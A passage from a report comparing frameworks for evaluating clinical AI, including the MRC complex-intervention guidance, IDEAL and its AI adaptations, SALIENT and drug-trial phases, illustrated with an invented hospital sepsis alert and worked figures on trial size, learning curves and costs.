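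For this purpose, the full report lists five questions that Ogilvie and colleagues proposed. They concern how far the intervention has developed, how a study would affect decisions, the plausible size and distribution of the effects, what the findings would add to existing evidence, and whether the study is feasible in the time available.

The question about size can be decisive for a single hospital. Suppose that 15% of the invented hospital's patients with sepsis die without the alert, or 150 a year. Preventing five of those deaths would reduce the rate to 14.5%. Chance alone typically moves the annual number of deaths by about 11 in either direction, so comparing one year with the next could not reliably detect the difference. A trial that randomised individual patients would need roughly 80,000 people with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and this hospital would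 take about 160 years to recruit both groups.

The assessors would therefore advise against a mortality trial in this hospital alone. The hospital could join many others in a larger trial or measure an intermediate outcome, such as the time to the first dose of antibiotics. Skivington and colleagues accept such outcomes where the programme theory justifies them. But giving antibiotics sooner would confirm only the part of the theory that leads up to treatment, and the hospital would have to rely on other research for the effect on deaths.

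After a feasibility study, the team uses progression criteria to decide what to do next. Some criteria concern the intervention and others the planned study. For the sepsis alert, the hospital might check whether clinicians respond to alerts promptly, and whether the time of antibiotic treatment is recorded for nearly every patient. Ideally, an independent committee helps draw up the criteria, everyone signs them off before data collection starts, and the committee makes the final recommendation.

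The full report recommends a traffic-light system. Green means the team can proceed, amber means it can probably fix the problem, and red means it can't. The invented hospital could set green at 60% of alerts answered within half an hour, the response rate it assumed in its theory. Between 40% and 60% would be amber, and anything lower would be red unless staff could name a cause and a remedy.

The hospital has to set these numbers itself, because the framework, like SALIENT, has no pass marks. Unlike SALIENT, it requires them to be chosen beforehand. Skivington and colleagues also want the wording to leave room for discussion, which is sensible when a criterion fails for a trivial reason but lets an enthusiastic team argue that a red result should be amber. The independent committee is meant to prevent this, but a hospital installing purchased software may not have one.

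A pilot that meets all its criteria still provides little evidence of benefit. The full report advises against using feasibility studies to estimate effects, because estimates from small samples are very imprecise. If a pilot on two wards recorded two fewer deaths, for example, the intervention would still need to be evaluated.

### Is clinical AI a complex intervention?

Under the MRC definition, an intervention can be complex in itself, because it has many components, requires several people to change their behaviour, works at more than one level of an organisation or allows flexible delivery. It can also be complex because its effect depends on the setting. Sepsis alerts are complex in both ways, and Lazzarino and colleagues (2024) describe introducing these alerts as a complex intervention that has to fit the teamwork and habits of hospital staff. The DECIDE-AI guideline (Vasey and colleagues)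 describes most AI decision support systems as complex interventions.

An autonomous reader is a harder case. One example is software that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and refers patients to a specialist without a clinician looking at the picture. It has one main component, and no doctor has to be persuaded to act on its results. Nobody can ignore its alerts out of fatigue, and it grades the same photograph the same way every time. In these respects it resembles a laboratory machine that measures blood sugar, which hospitals adopt after checking its accuracy, without a programme theory.

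That comparison fits the reading of the photograph but not the service around it. Someone still has to take a usable photograph, the patient has to attend the referral, and the eye clinic has to have a free appointment. If the software refers too many healthy people, patients who need treatment wait longer. Removing the clinician also removes someone who might have noticed that a photograph was blurred or belonged to someone else. Even the software's accuracy depends partly on context, because a different camera or population can cause dataset shift.

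The autonomous reader is simpler than the sepsis alert, though it is still a complex intervention by the MRC definition. This difference should affect the order of the research. According to the full report, efficacy and effectiveness are likely to be the first uncertainties when an intervention should have much the same effect everywhere, while acceptability and fit may come first when the effect depends heavily on the setting. A team with an autonomous reader could reasonably begin with a strict accuracy study and turn to referrals and clinic capacity later. For the sepsis alert, the hospital should investigate the response on the wards before it spends years improving the score.

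"Few interventions are truly simple", Skivington and colleagues write. Their examples include a small iron fish that villagers in Cambodia put in the cooking pot to treat anaemia. It worked in some communities but brought little benefit in another region, where the anaemia was mainly due to inherited blood disorders. By this standard nearly every AI tool is complex, so asking whether a tool is complex is less useful than asking which features of the setting could reverse the decision to adopt it.

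### The framework in AI projects

The Dutch ADFICE_IT project used the framework to develop decision support to help doctors take older patients off drugs that increase the risk of falls. The system includes both a model that predicts each patient's risk of falling and advice drawn from guidelines and expert consensus, so only part of it is clinical AI.

*Development of the ADFICE_IT clinical decision support system to assist deprescribing* describes a development phase that included a European survey of what helps or hinders doctors in using such systems, interviews about what clinicians need to trust them, and a literature review on communicating risk. The feasibility phase included usability tests. *Effects of a clinical decision support system and patient portal* describes the next step, a planned trial that randomises groups rather than individual patients and includes process and economic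 evaluations.

The survey and interviews shaped the system's design, and the researchers did them before they had a trial to run. It is impossible to know whether they would have done so without the framework, because there was no comparison project. The researchers published the trial protocol while they were still validating the prediction model externally, which shows a limit of the framework. SALIENT lists external validation as a task, but the MRC phases do not include it. A team can therefore follow the MRC framework conscientiously and reach the trial protocol before it knows how well its model performs on other patients.

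### Too general for deployment?

Äng, Bohman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advancing AI-based clinical decision support for complex interventions requires an operationalized framework* that the MRC guidance does not fully capture the adaptive, data-driven way AI systems develop. They work on chronic pain, where treatment combines exercise, education, psychological therapy and drugs, and AI might help choose the right combination for each patient. They want to extend the framework into a phased roadmap with mandatory checkpoints for bias, explainability and fit with clinical work.

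Skivington and colleagues would probably agree with much of the description. They call their framework "meta-guidance", meaning a high-level plan that refers readers to detailed documents on particular methods. It is meant to help researchers choose questions and designs, and they acknowledge in the full report that some readers may prefer more detail.

The MRC framework leaves detail to other documents, which is a fair defence against the charge of vagueness if those documents exist and readers find them. Detailed documents do exist for process evaluation and health economics, and the full report lists them. The framework's specific advice on digital tools is mostly about refinement. Someone who relied on the framework alone would not learn to run a sepsis model silently before showing its output to staff, or to check when each blood result reaches the live record.

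The remedy Äng and colleagues propose is incomplete, because their short letter does not say what result would pass any of the checkpoints. SALIENT already sets out staged tasks for AI and covers workflow and bias. A hospital can use SALIENT as its task list and the MRC framework to develop the programme theory, set progression criteria and ask whether a study is worth doing.

There is little evidence that following the MRC framework leads to better interventions, in AI or any other field. Skivington and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had properly monitored the use and impact of the earlier editions. They published a checklist with the new edition, partly to help monitor its use and impact. Researchers can attach the checklist to funding applications and papers.

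## The IDEAL stages for surgical innovation and their adaptation to AI

The MRC advises against changing an intervention during its evaluation, but surgeons developing a new operation cannot follow this advice at first. IDEAL allows for this through its stages of idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study, which several groups have adapted to clinical AI.

### Why surgery needed its own pathway

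*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which surgery differs from drug treatment. Results depend on the skill and experience of the surgeon and the team. Surgeons refine the technique and instruments as they go along. Surgeons and patients also have strong preferences, which makes randomisation difficult. A surgeon convinced that keyhole surgery is better may be unwilling to randomise patients, and a patient who came for it may refuse to risk being assigned open surgery.

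New operations and devices can become widespread before doctors recognise the risks. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) gives silicone breast implants, vaginal mesh and metal-on-metal hip replacements as examples. The group behind the 2009 recommendations accepted that it might be impossible to change how surgeons innovate. According to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, they adapted the methods of evaluation to the existing process instead.

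### From first patient to routine surveillance

The table combines the stage summary in Ota, Smith and colleagues (2020), *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, with the stage definitions in the IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Framework*. These definitions include the conditions for ending stages 2a and 2b. For the other stages, the end condition follows from the stage's purpose.

| Stage | Purpose | Patients and surgeons | Usual study | What ends the stage |
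|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | Test before any use in humans | No patients | Simulators, cadavers, animals | It is ready for a first patient |
| 1. Idea | Show that it can be done | Fewer than ten patients, highly selected; very few surgeons | Structured case reports | Proof of concept |
| 2a. Development | Refine the technique | Few, selected patients; few surgeons | Prospective development study | The technique is stable |
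| 2b. Exploration | Learn the technique and prepare a trial | Many patients; a wider group of surgeons | Prospective cohort or feasibility trial | Surgeons agree on the procedure and have dealt with the obstacles to a trial |
| 3. Assessment | Compare with current treatment | Many patients, well defined; many surgeons | Randomised trial where possible | A reliable comparison |
| 4. Long-term study | Find rare and late effects | Everyone eligible | Registry or routine database | Nothing; surveillance continues |

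Published studies give an idea of how many patients "few" and "many" mean. Olivier and colleagues reviewed 104 studies that used IDEAL. Of the 18 at stage 1, 12 had ten patients or fewer. Of the 41 at stage 2a, 31 had 11 to 50, and of the 12 at stage 2b, seven had more than 100.

At stage 1, surgeons should tell their hospital before they try the new procedure and report every case, including the failures, ideally in an open online register. Before stage 2a, they should register a protocol that sets out which patients are eligible, how the operation works and which outcomes they will measure. Stage 2b brings in more surgeons at several centres, who have to agree on what the procedure involves. Otherwise a trial at stage 3 would compare the established operation with several different operations under one name. According to *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation*, the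 designers of a surgical trial have to work out how to define the intervention, who should deliver it and how to deal with surgeons' and patients' preferences.

### The 2019 update, devices and robots

*No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) updated the framework after expert meetings in Oxford in 2016 and New York in 2017. It added stage 0 and discussed the ethical issues at each stage. It also recommended registries (databases of everyone who receives a particular treatment) at all stages. A surgeon could learn from a stage 1 registry that a colleague elsewhere had already tried and abandoned the same idea.

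Under IDEAL-D, a separate version for medical devices published in 2016, most modifications should happen at the preclinical stage, whereas in the original framework they mainly happen in stage 2a. An engineer can redesign an implant many times before it is used in patients, but a surgeon learns much about a new operation only by performing it. A clinical AI model is closer to the implant, since developers can revise it against stored records without affecting anyone's care, but its interface and workflow are more like the operation because staff have to use them before anyone knows whether they work.

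In January 2024, Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues published recommendations for surgical robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*. They grouped the stages into early development (0 to 2a), comparative evaluation (2b and 3) and long-term monitoring (4), and considered each from four perspectives taken from IDEAL-D: the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system. The University of Oxford's *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots* (2024) gives examples of what researchers need to do, such as checking the claim that robots are more comfortable for surgeons to use, establishing who is accountable when a partly autonomous robot makes a mistake, and finding out whether the benefits justify the cost.

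If a surgical robot contains AI, developers should first examine the AI separately, then test it in computer simulations and on simulators before the robot is used on a patient. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) endorse this sequence in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgical society. They point out that a surgeon has no time to check the AI's advice about where to cut, and cannot undo the cut if the advice was wrong.

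The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) argues that AI and growing autonomy make static methods of evaluation redundant, so evaluation must be continuous. But a stage 3 trial needs a version of the robot that stays the same. Continuous monitoring can detect a fall in performance after an update, but without a comparison group it is poor at showing whether patients do better with the robot than without it.

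Hospitals have also bought robots faster than researchers have evaluated them. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that Intuitive's da Vinci robot was the only platform that had been fully evaluated, after more than 20 years. Most others had reached only stages 0 to 2b. Zhang and colleagues note that use of robots kept rising even though the randomised ROLARR trial found no significant advantage over ordinary keyhole surgery.

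### Recording changes in stage 2a

During stage 2a, the team should record what it changed, when, why and with what effect on outcomes. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes how Dutch surgeons did this for a new way of removing the oesophagus. They assessed every operation with a form that worked on a phone and covered four phases: the neck, the chest, the abdomen and the joining of the remaining parts. Surgeons could rate their satisfaction with individual steps and note what they had changed and what to improve next time.

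The team with the invented sepsis alert could keep the same kind of record during its pilot. The entries below are invented too.

| What the team changed | When | Why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent alerts to the nurse in charge as well as the bedside nurse | After 40 alerts | Bedside nurses missed alerts during drug rounds | Prompt responses rose from 45% to 60% |
| Raised the threshold | After 120 alerts | Night staff complained of false alarms | Fewer alerts; sensitivity fell from 80% to 74% |
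| Added a pop-up to the drug chart | After 150 alerts | To reach doctors sooner | No faster treatment; the pop-up hid doses, so the team removed it after a week |

The third entry may be the most useful to another hospital, because if a team reports only its final design, others may repeat its mistake. The second entry shows why the record should include outcomes. Sensitivity is still above the 70% minimum that the team agreed beforehand, but another drop of the same size would take it below.

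Published records are often much less detailed than this. Olivier and colleagues found 425 modifications in 76 of their 104 studies. Two-thirds of the modifications concerned the procedure, 22% the device and 11% the choice of patients. Only six studies stated whether a change was planned or spontaneous, and some authors wrote little more than that the technique needed refining. Only four of the 12 studies at stage 2b reported any modifications. The techniques may have become stable, or surgeons may have stopped recording changes, and a reader cannot tell which.

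Part of the trouble is that surgeons have no accepted definition of a modification, so they have no agreed way to decide when a technique has stopped changing and can therefore leave stage 2a. Olivier and colleagues chose studies that named IDEAL in the title or abstract because they expected those researchers to be the most careful, so surgical research in general is probably worse. They are using the findings to develop a checklist.

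### Learning curves in stage 2b

A learning curve is the change in a surgeon's results with practice. To analyse one, a team plots an outcome, such as operating time or complications, against the number of operations each surgeon has done so far. It then looks for the point at which the results level off.

Suppose the established operation for a condition has a complication rate of 10%, and a surgeon takes up a new one. The surgeon's results are commonly tracked with a cumulative sum chart, which plots a running total. Each operation with a complication adds 0.9 to the total, and each one without subtracts 0.1, so the line climbs while the complication rate is above 10%, stays level at 10% and falls when the rate is lower. If six of the surgeon's first 20 operations lead to complications, the total reaches 4.0 (6 × 0.9 − 14 × 0.1). If two of the next 20 do, the total is still 4.0 after 40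 operations. The curve levels off after about 20 operations, when the surgeon's complication rate with the new operation matches that of the old one.

A trial that included all 40 operations would record eight complications, a rate of 20%, and the new operation would look twice as dangerous as the old one. Studying surgeons' learning before the trial would let the team avoid this by admitting only surgeons who had done at least 20 of the new operations, or by planning to analyse the early ones separately.

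One surgeon's chart is weak evidence, because the difference between six complications in 20 operations and two in 20 could easily be due to chance. Combining several surgeons' results helps if the team aligns them by experience, with everyone's first operation at the same point on the chart. Ordering the operations by calendar date would mix experts with newcomers. The team also has to allow for changes in the patients. Surgeons may begin with straightforward cases and accept harder ones as they gain confidence, so the complication rate could stay the same while their skill improves. To correct for this, the team can replace the fixed 10% with each patient's expected risk.

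The learning curve also limits what a hospital can conclude from results elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues advise assessors of surgical robots to use evidence from surgeons with similar experience and a similar volume of operations. A hospital that does 20 robotic operations a year should not expect the same results as one that does 500.

With clinical AI, the users go through a learning curve as they find out when to rely on the tool, and their performance can get worse as well as better. Suppose nurses in the invented hospital responded promptly to 80% of alerts in the first month of a pilot, and the share fell steadily to 45% in the sixth as they tired of false alarms. With the same number of alerts each month, the average would be just over 62%, which meets the team's "green" criterion of 60%, but the sixth month's rate would be well into amber. A monthly chart would show the decline, and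 the team could deal with it before starting a trial.

### How researchers use IDEAL

Most of the studies that name IDEAL come from the early stages. In the review by Olivier and colleagues, 41 of the 104 studies (39%) were at stage 2a and 18 at stage 1, while only five were at stage 3 and one at stage 4. Surgeons do run randomised trials, but a review that searches for the word IDEAL would miss those that don't use it. Ota and colleagues cite a count of 401 randomised trials on conditions that neurosurgeons treat, published between 2003 and 2016, and suggest that researchers usually call such trials phase 3 or simply randomised trials.

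Researchers also assign their studies to the wrong stage. Olivier and colleagues describe a "stage 1" study with 37 patients. They also describe one that labelled a laboratory simulation stage 1, the first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b, although by IDEAL's definitions these were stages 0, 1 and 2a. *Using the Da Vinci Single Port Robotic Platform in Abdominal Wall Surgery* likewise presents work on simulators, cadavers and pigs as stages 1 and 2a. In neurosurgery, Ota and colleagues found only 14 original studies in ten years that cited the IDEAL papers, and judged that five of them had applied the framework correctly.

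A wrong label matters because the stage determines the study design and the level of oversight. A reader who sees "stage 2b" may assume that surgeons have already settled the technique, when the study included only 18 patients. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the reasons given in 48 papers for their choice of stage. Most cited gaps in the published evidence or unknown safety and feasibility. None of the papers defined words such as "novel" or "innovation", and 12 did not report any ethical or other approval.

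### The orthopaedic pathway

*The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024) applies IDEAL to AI in trauma and orthopaedics. It keeps IDEAL's stage numbering from 0 to 4 but changes what the stages contain. Its running example is a program that uses the X-ray taken at the time of injury to estimate whether a broken collarbone will fail to heal without surgery.

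At stage 0, AI specialists, clinicians, patients and policymakers outline the concept and its risks. At stage 1, developers train the program on stored images from patients with known outcomes. Stage 2a is external validation on images from other populations or hospitals. At stage 2b, the program first runs silently, and then doctors in the fracture clinic see its estimate when they choose a treatment. Stage 3 is a randomised trial at several hospitals, perhaps with the share of patients whose bone heals as its main outcome. Stage 4 combines rollout with monitoring.

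Making external validation a separate stage fills a gap in the MRC framework. Under this pathway, the Dutch project on drugs and falls in older people would have had to finish validation before planning a trial.

The advice on what to do with the results is riskier. If the program does badly at another hospital, the pathway advises developers to tune it on the wider set of patients and test it again to show that it has improved. A test on the same patients would mostly show how well the developers had fitted the program to them. To learn whether it will work at the next hospital, they would need patients whose data they had not used for tuning. The pathway calls for multiple external validations, so a careful team could keep one dataset back for this test.

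### IDEAL-AI

Neurosurgeons and radiologists in Canada proposed the newest adaptation, IDEAL-AI, for radiology and image-guided neurosurgery (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, *From scanner to scalpel*, September 2026). It has IDEAL's five named stages, with three "domains" running through all of them: validation; governance, regulation and ethics; and patient and system outcomes. A team works on all three from the start and repeats its tests as it adds hospitals. For example, it would repeat an early check for bias when a new hospital brought in a different mix of patients.

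At the idea stage, the team writes down the model's intended use and how its output is expected to benefit patients. It also sets its thresholds for proceeding or stopping before it tunes the model. This goes further than the MRC advice to agree on criteria before a feasibility study, and it gives developers less opportunity to choose whichever measure makes the finished model look best.

Saini and colleagues illustrate the stages with software that outlines a glioma, a type of brain tumour, on a scan to help a surgeon plan an operation. Developers usually judge such software by its Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. If each outline contains 50 ml and they share 45 ml, the score is 0.90, and the software has missed 5 ml of tumour and included 5 ml of other tissue. The score would be the same whether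 those errors were in a harmless place or next to the area that controls speech.

| IDEAL-AI stage | Study of the glioma software | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | First test on a computer, against expert outlines | Proof of concept, with failures made public |
| Development | Stored scans from one or a few hospitals, then a silent trial where feasible | Thresholds met, and no unresolved catastrophic type of error |
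| Exploration | Live pilot at more hospitals, with surgeons and radiologists checking every outline | Feasible, safe, acceptable to staff and stable across sites |
| Assessment | Comparison of a locked version with standard planning at several hospitals, randomised where feasible | Meaningful benefit without unacceptable harm or inequity |
| Long-term | Monitoring through registries and software logs | None; each major update goes back to an earlier stage |

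In the pilot, researchers record how often staff correct the outline and whether it alters the surgical plan. In the comparison, they measure how much tumour the surgeon removed, new neurological deficits and quality of life. Saini and colleagues conclude that research on glioma software often stops at the first or second stage despite high Dice scores. Like the MRC guidance, their plan requires thresholds but lets each team set the values.

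The development stage in IDEAL-AI differs from IDEAL's stage 2a, in which surgeons operate on patients while they refine the technique. In IDEAL-AI, nobody acts on the software's output until the exploration stage, so the first live use falls in a stage that already aims to cover more hospitals and clinicians. Staff are likely to want many changes to the interface and workflow during the pilot, but the glioma plan does not include a log of them. A team could add one from IDEAL's stage 2a.

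### Whether patient numbers still mark maturity

In the original framework, the number of patients rises from stage to stage and is a rough sign of maturity. Saini and colleagues reject this measure for AI, because developers can train a model on millions of records without any live use. The team with the invented sepsis alert could test it on five years of admissions, covering 100,000 patients, and still not know whether nurses would respond to it. A surgeon who has performed a new operation on 100 patients knows far more about how it works in practice.

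Saini and colleagues therefore assign a stage by the tool's intended use and risk, the variety of sites and scanners, how common the outcome is, the precision of the estimates, the ability to detect differences between subgroups, and the stability of the model. They also ask whether the evaluation is retrospective, silent or live. Sample size depends on what the team needs to know. If a silent trial of the sepsis alert covered 1,000 admissions, about 50 patients would have sepsis, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would require about 250 patients with sepsis, or three months of admissions.

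Saini and colleagues are right that stored records should not count towards maturity. But the small numbers in IDEAL's early stages also limit how many people undergo a procedure that nobody yet understands, and the same reason applies to AI once it goes live. The hypothetical alert fires ten times a day across the hospital, so within a week it would affect more patients than most stage 2a studies include. Software can also go live in many hospitals at once, while a new operation spreads only as fast as surgeons learn it. Counting only the patients whose care the tool could have affected would keep this protection without letting stored records count towards maturity. Saini and colleagues do not propose such a count, although their glioma pilot does include staged safety reviews.

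No longer using patient numbers to identify a study's stage also makes staging mistakes harder to notice. Olivier and colleagues could see that a "stage 1" study with 37 patients was unusual because IDEAL expects fewer than ten. A reader of an IDEAL-AI study would have to weigh half a dozen considerations with no fixed order of importance, and surgeons have misjudged the stage of their studies even under simpler rules. The most useful of these considerations is whether the evaluation was retrospective, silent or live. Anyone can check this in a paper's methods section, and it would prevent a team from presenting results on stored data as evidence of clinical readiness.

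*A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment* (Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues, 2026) adapts IDEAL for digital health tools and includes a stage for shadow mode between preclinical work and early clinical use. One of the researchers is Peter McCulloch, the first author of the 2009 IDEAL recommendations. The group completed a consensus exercise with outside experts in April 2026 and is now testing the approach in pilot studies.

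IDEAL-AI is still a proposal. It was published just over two months ago, and no published study appears to have applied it yet. Saini and colleagues compare it with nine other frameworks and resources, but not with SALIENT or the orthopaedic pathway. A hospital that already uses either would have to work out for itself what IDEAL-AI adds.

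## How the stages line up and how to choose a framework

The frameworks number their stages differently, so combining them means first working out which stages correspond. In the DECIDE-AI paper, Vasey and colleagues include a figure that lines up the phases of drug development and the IDEAL stages with five steps for AI: computer tests on stored data, silent evaluation, early live use, a comparative study and surveillance. Van der Vegt and colleagues built SALIENT on the same steps, so it fits in easily. The figure leaves out the MRC framework, but the MRC phase definitions show roughly where those phases belong.

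| What happens | Drug phases | SALIENT | IDEAL | MRC framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the intervention | No numbered phase | I. Definition | No separate stage | Development or identification |
| Tests that involve no live patients | Preclinical | II. Retrospective study | 0. Preclinical | Development or identification |
| Live patients, output hidden from staff | **No counterpart** | III. Silent trial | **No counterpart** | **Not named**; could go under feasibility |
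| First small-scale use that affects care | 1 and 2 | IV. Pilot | 1, 2a and 2b | Feasibility |
| Large comparison | 3 | V. Large trial or rollout | 3. Assessment | Evaluation |
| Spread into routine care | No numbered phase | V, shared with the trial | No separate stage | Implementation |
| Long-term surveillance | 4 | No stage, only monitoring tasks | 4. Long-term study | Implementation |

Drug developers and surgeons have no silent trial because they can't give a patient a drug or an operation without affecting the patient. The closest equivalent is in laboratory medicine, where researchers can run a new blood test on leftover samples and withhold the results from the doctors.

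The stages in the pilot row also don't match one to one. SALIENT has one stage where drug trials have two phases and IDEAL has three stages, which cover the first few patients, a period of refinement, and the extension to more surgeons. A hospital that treats its AI pilot as a single study can easily mix these stages, for example by rewording the alert every week while measuring how well nurses respond to it.

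Stages in the same row don't necessarily produce equally strong evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, warns that researchers often cite very different kinds of study together as though they supported the same claims about deployment. A silent trial of the invented sepsis alert could show how accurate the alert is on the hospital's current patients, but not whether anyone would act on it.

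### What the stages divide up

SALIENT divides the building of a system into stages, and a project advances as more of the parts work together. The MRC phases divide up research questions. IDEAL's stages follow a technique as it matures from one surgeon's first attempt to a standard operation that many surgeons perform. Drug trial phases follow the growing number of people who take an unchanged product.

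Suppose the pilot in the invented hospital shows that the alert usually fires an hour after doctors have started antibiotics. With SALIENT, the team would look for the faulty component, perhaps a data pipeline that waits for the last blood result, then update it and reconnect the system. Under the MRC framework, the delay would be an unresolved uncertainty, which could justify repeating the feasibility phase or reconsidering the programme theory. Under IDEAL, the team would log the delay and its attempts to fix it, and would not move to the next stage until the alert had stopped changing. The hospital could sensibly do all of this, but the MRC framework is the most likely to lead it to ask whether these wards need an alert at all.

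### Order of work and freedom to change

Companies test drugs in a set order because regulators want to see results from small studies before large ones begin. SALIENT is also a sequence, partly because a team can't pilot an alert before it has a live data feed. IDEAL has conditions for leaving its middle stages. Skivington and colleagues let researchers start at any phase, and their examples include natural experiments, in which the evaluation takes place during or after rollout.

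Clinical AI may also have to return to an earlier stage years after rollout. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, describes a governance system in which monitoring the deployed model determines when a new formal evaluation is needed. The MRC framework allows for such a return. Teams using SALIENT would have to decide for themselves which stage to repeat.

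The frameworks differ more sharply on when an intervention may change. Under IDEAL, surgeons should have stopped changing an operation by stage 3, and the MRC framework discourages changes during a study of effect. SALIENT's stage V tasks still include an update process, and none requires the system to stay fixed during the trial.

A freeze is hard to maintain. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, concludes that prospective AI trials often evaluate "moving targets", because developers retrain and update their systems and vendors release new versions. For a trial of the sepsis alert, the safest approach is to follow the MRC rule and record any unavoidable change as a surgeon would in IDEAL stage 2a.

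### Who decides to go on

An outside body decides whether a company may sell a drug, but hospitals have no such body for most decisions about AI. Under SALIENT, the hospital chooses the model and judges whether it is ready through its own governance. Under the MRC framework, an independent committee should preferably make the recommendation, using criteria that the team fixed beforehand. IDEAL depends on agreement among surgeons.

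Saini and colleagues add a more definite arrangement to IDEAL-AI, suggesting that hospitals set up a Clinical AI Oversight Board of clinicians, data scientists, IT and quality managers, ethicists, patient representatives and lawyers or regulatory experts. The board would decide what evidence the hospital needs before it deploys or expands a tool, and when it must stop using the tool. This is a sensible way to fill the gap in SALIENT, though a board may find it hard to be impartial about a product that its hospital has already paid for.

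### Where costs come in

The MRC framework includes economic considerations in every phase. Skivington and colleagues suggest modelling costs at the feasibility stage to check whether the likely benefits would justify the intervention and the remaining research. They often prefer listing all the costs and consequences, including those outside the health service, over calculating a single ratio of cost to health gain.

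SALIENT's only economic task is a cost-benefit analysis at stage I, and it has no later task to revise that analysis. IDEAL introduces cost-effectiveness only in its later stages. Wilson, Boaden and Harvey (2015), in *Plans to accelerate innovation in health systems are less than IDEAL*, call this a major shortcoming and want innovators to record their resource use from the start.

The DECIDE-AI panel dropped both health economics items from its initial list of 54 candidates. Experts rated each item from 1 to 9, and the economic items were the only ones with a median below 7. Their median of 6 counted as "important but not critical", and many experts commented that economics was a separate part of evaluation. But the experts disagreed widely. The middle half of the ratings ran from 2 to 9, so at least a quarter of the experts gave the items the top score. The decision concerned what an early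 study must report and is not advice for hospitals to ignore costs in a pilot.

The invented sepsis alert shows why one early cost estimate is not enough. Suppose each alert takes 20 minutes of a nurse's time at £30 an hour, and the software costs £100,000 a year. Responding to 3,650 alerts would cost £36,500, bringing the total to £136,500. Under the earlier assumptions, the alert prevents 4.8 deaths, at about £28,000 each. If specificity on live patients fell to 69%, there would be 6,690 alerts and the total would rise to £166,900. If prompt responses also fell from 60% to 45%, the alert would prevent only 3.6 deaths, at about £46,000 each. An analysis done only at stage I would have underestimated the cost per death prevented by about 40%. The hospital could have corrected most of that error by repeating the analysis after the silent trial and pilot.

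### What counts as finished

Regulatory approval gives drug development a clear end point, although phase 4 studies continue while the drug is on sale. IDEAL's last stage has no end, because surgeons keep watching for late complications. SALIENT ends with a large trial or rollout.

The MRC framework gives the most detail on the move from a successful trial to ordinary use. One of its examples is ASSIST, a smoking prevention programme in which pupils influenced their classmates. After the trial, the researchers wrote a manual that separated the critical components from those that a school could adapt or drop. They also trained the trainers and planned long-term quality checks. A hospital could write a similar manual for its sepsis alert, for example requiring a named nurse to answer every alert but letting each ward choose between pagers and phones.

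None of the four frameworks has a stage for withdrawing an intervention that no longer works. Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2024), in *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, reviewed 25 other plans for clinical AI and also found no discussion of when or how to decommission a tool.

### From validation to routine use

| Framework | What it offers for this step | What it leaves out |
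|---|---|---|
| SALIENT | Tasks for the live data feed, interface, workflow and staff training | The results that would justify going on; a stage for the years after rollout |
| MRC framework | Programme theory, progression criteria, economics, planning for implementation | External validation, the silent trial and the live data feed |
| IDEAL | A record of changes, learning curves, a stable technique before any trial | Stored and live data; a programme theory; early costs |
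| Drug phases | Small studies before large ones; a decision by an outside regulator | Frequent updates; whether a given hospital can make the product work |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that IDEAL has no programme theory because the theory of an operation is usually obvious. The benefit of removing a blocked section of bowel, for example, needs little explanation. An alert, however, works only through a chain of other people's actions, so the team has to write the theory down.

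Laws and reporting guidelines don't fill these gaps. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* (2024) argues that both leave out the factors that decide whether clinicians use a tool at the bedside, such as fear of losing autonomy, a confusing interface or an unreliable internet connection. It proposes that trials measure both how well the implementation went and the effect on patients. In the sepsis example, a trial would report the share of alerts that nurses answered promptly as well as the number of deaths. A hospital could then tell whether the alerts were useless or were useful but nurses had no time to answer them.

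### Frameworks that borrow the drug phases

Several groups have divided the evaluation of AI into phases modelled on drug trials, which helps because doctors already know the terms. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) set out five phases in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*.

| Phase | For a drug | For AI in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop the compound; test it in the laboratory and in animals | Study what users need; check the data; develop and test the algorithm |
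| 1 | Find the dose and the toxic effects | Set the threshold; test on real-world data; try the design on simulated cases |
| 2 | Look for early signs of benefit and for side effects | Have the intended users test it in a medical setting, including a pilot |
| 3 | Run a large trial | Compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who do not |
| 4 | Watch for harm after approval | Watch for harm and for falling performance |

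*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) uses four phases instead: pre-clinical, exploratory, definitive and post-market. The most recent version, by You and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), has phases for safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, presents their plan as a way for whole health systems to move AI from pilot projects to deployment at scale.

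Phase numbers can be misleading for AI. Park and colleagues' phase 1 consists mainly of computer tests and simulated cases, while Vasey and colleagues match phases 1 and 2 to early live use. A company could therefore say its sepsis model had "completed phase 1" even if no clinician had ever used it on a ward. A buyer would learn more by asking whether the model's output could have affected any patient's care.

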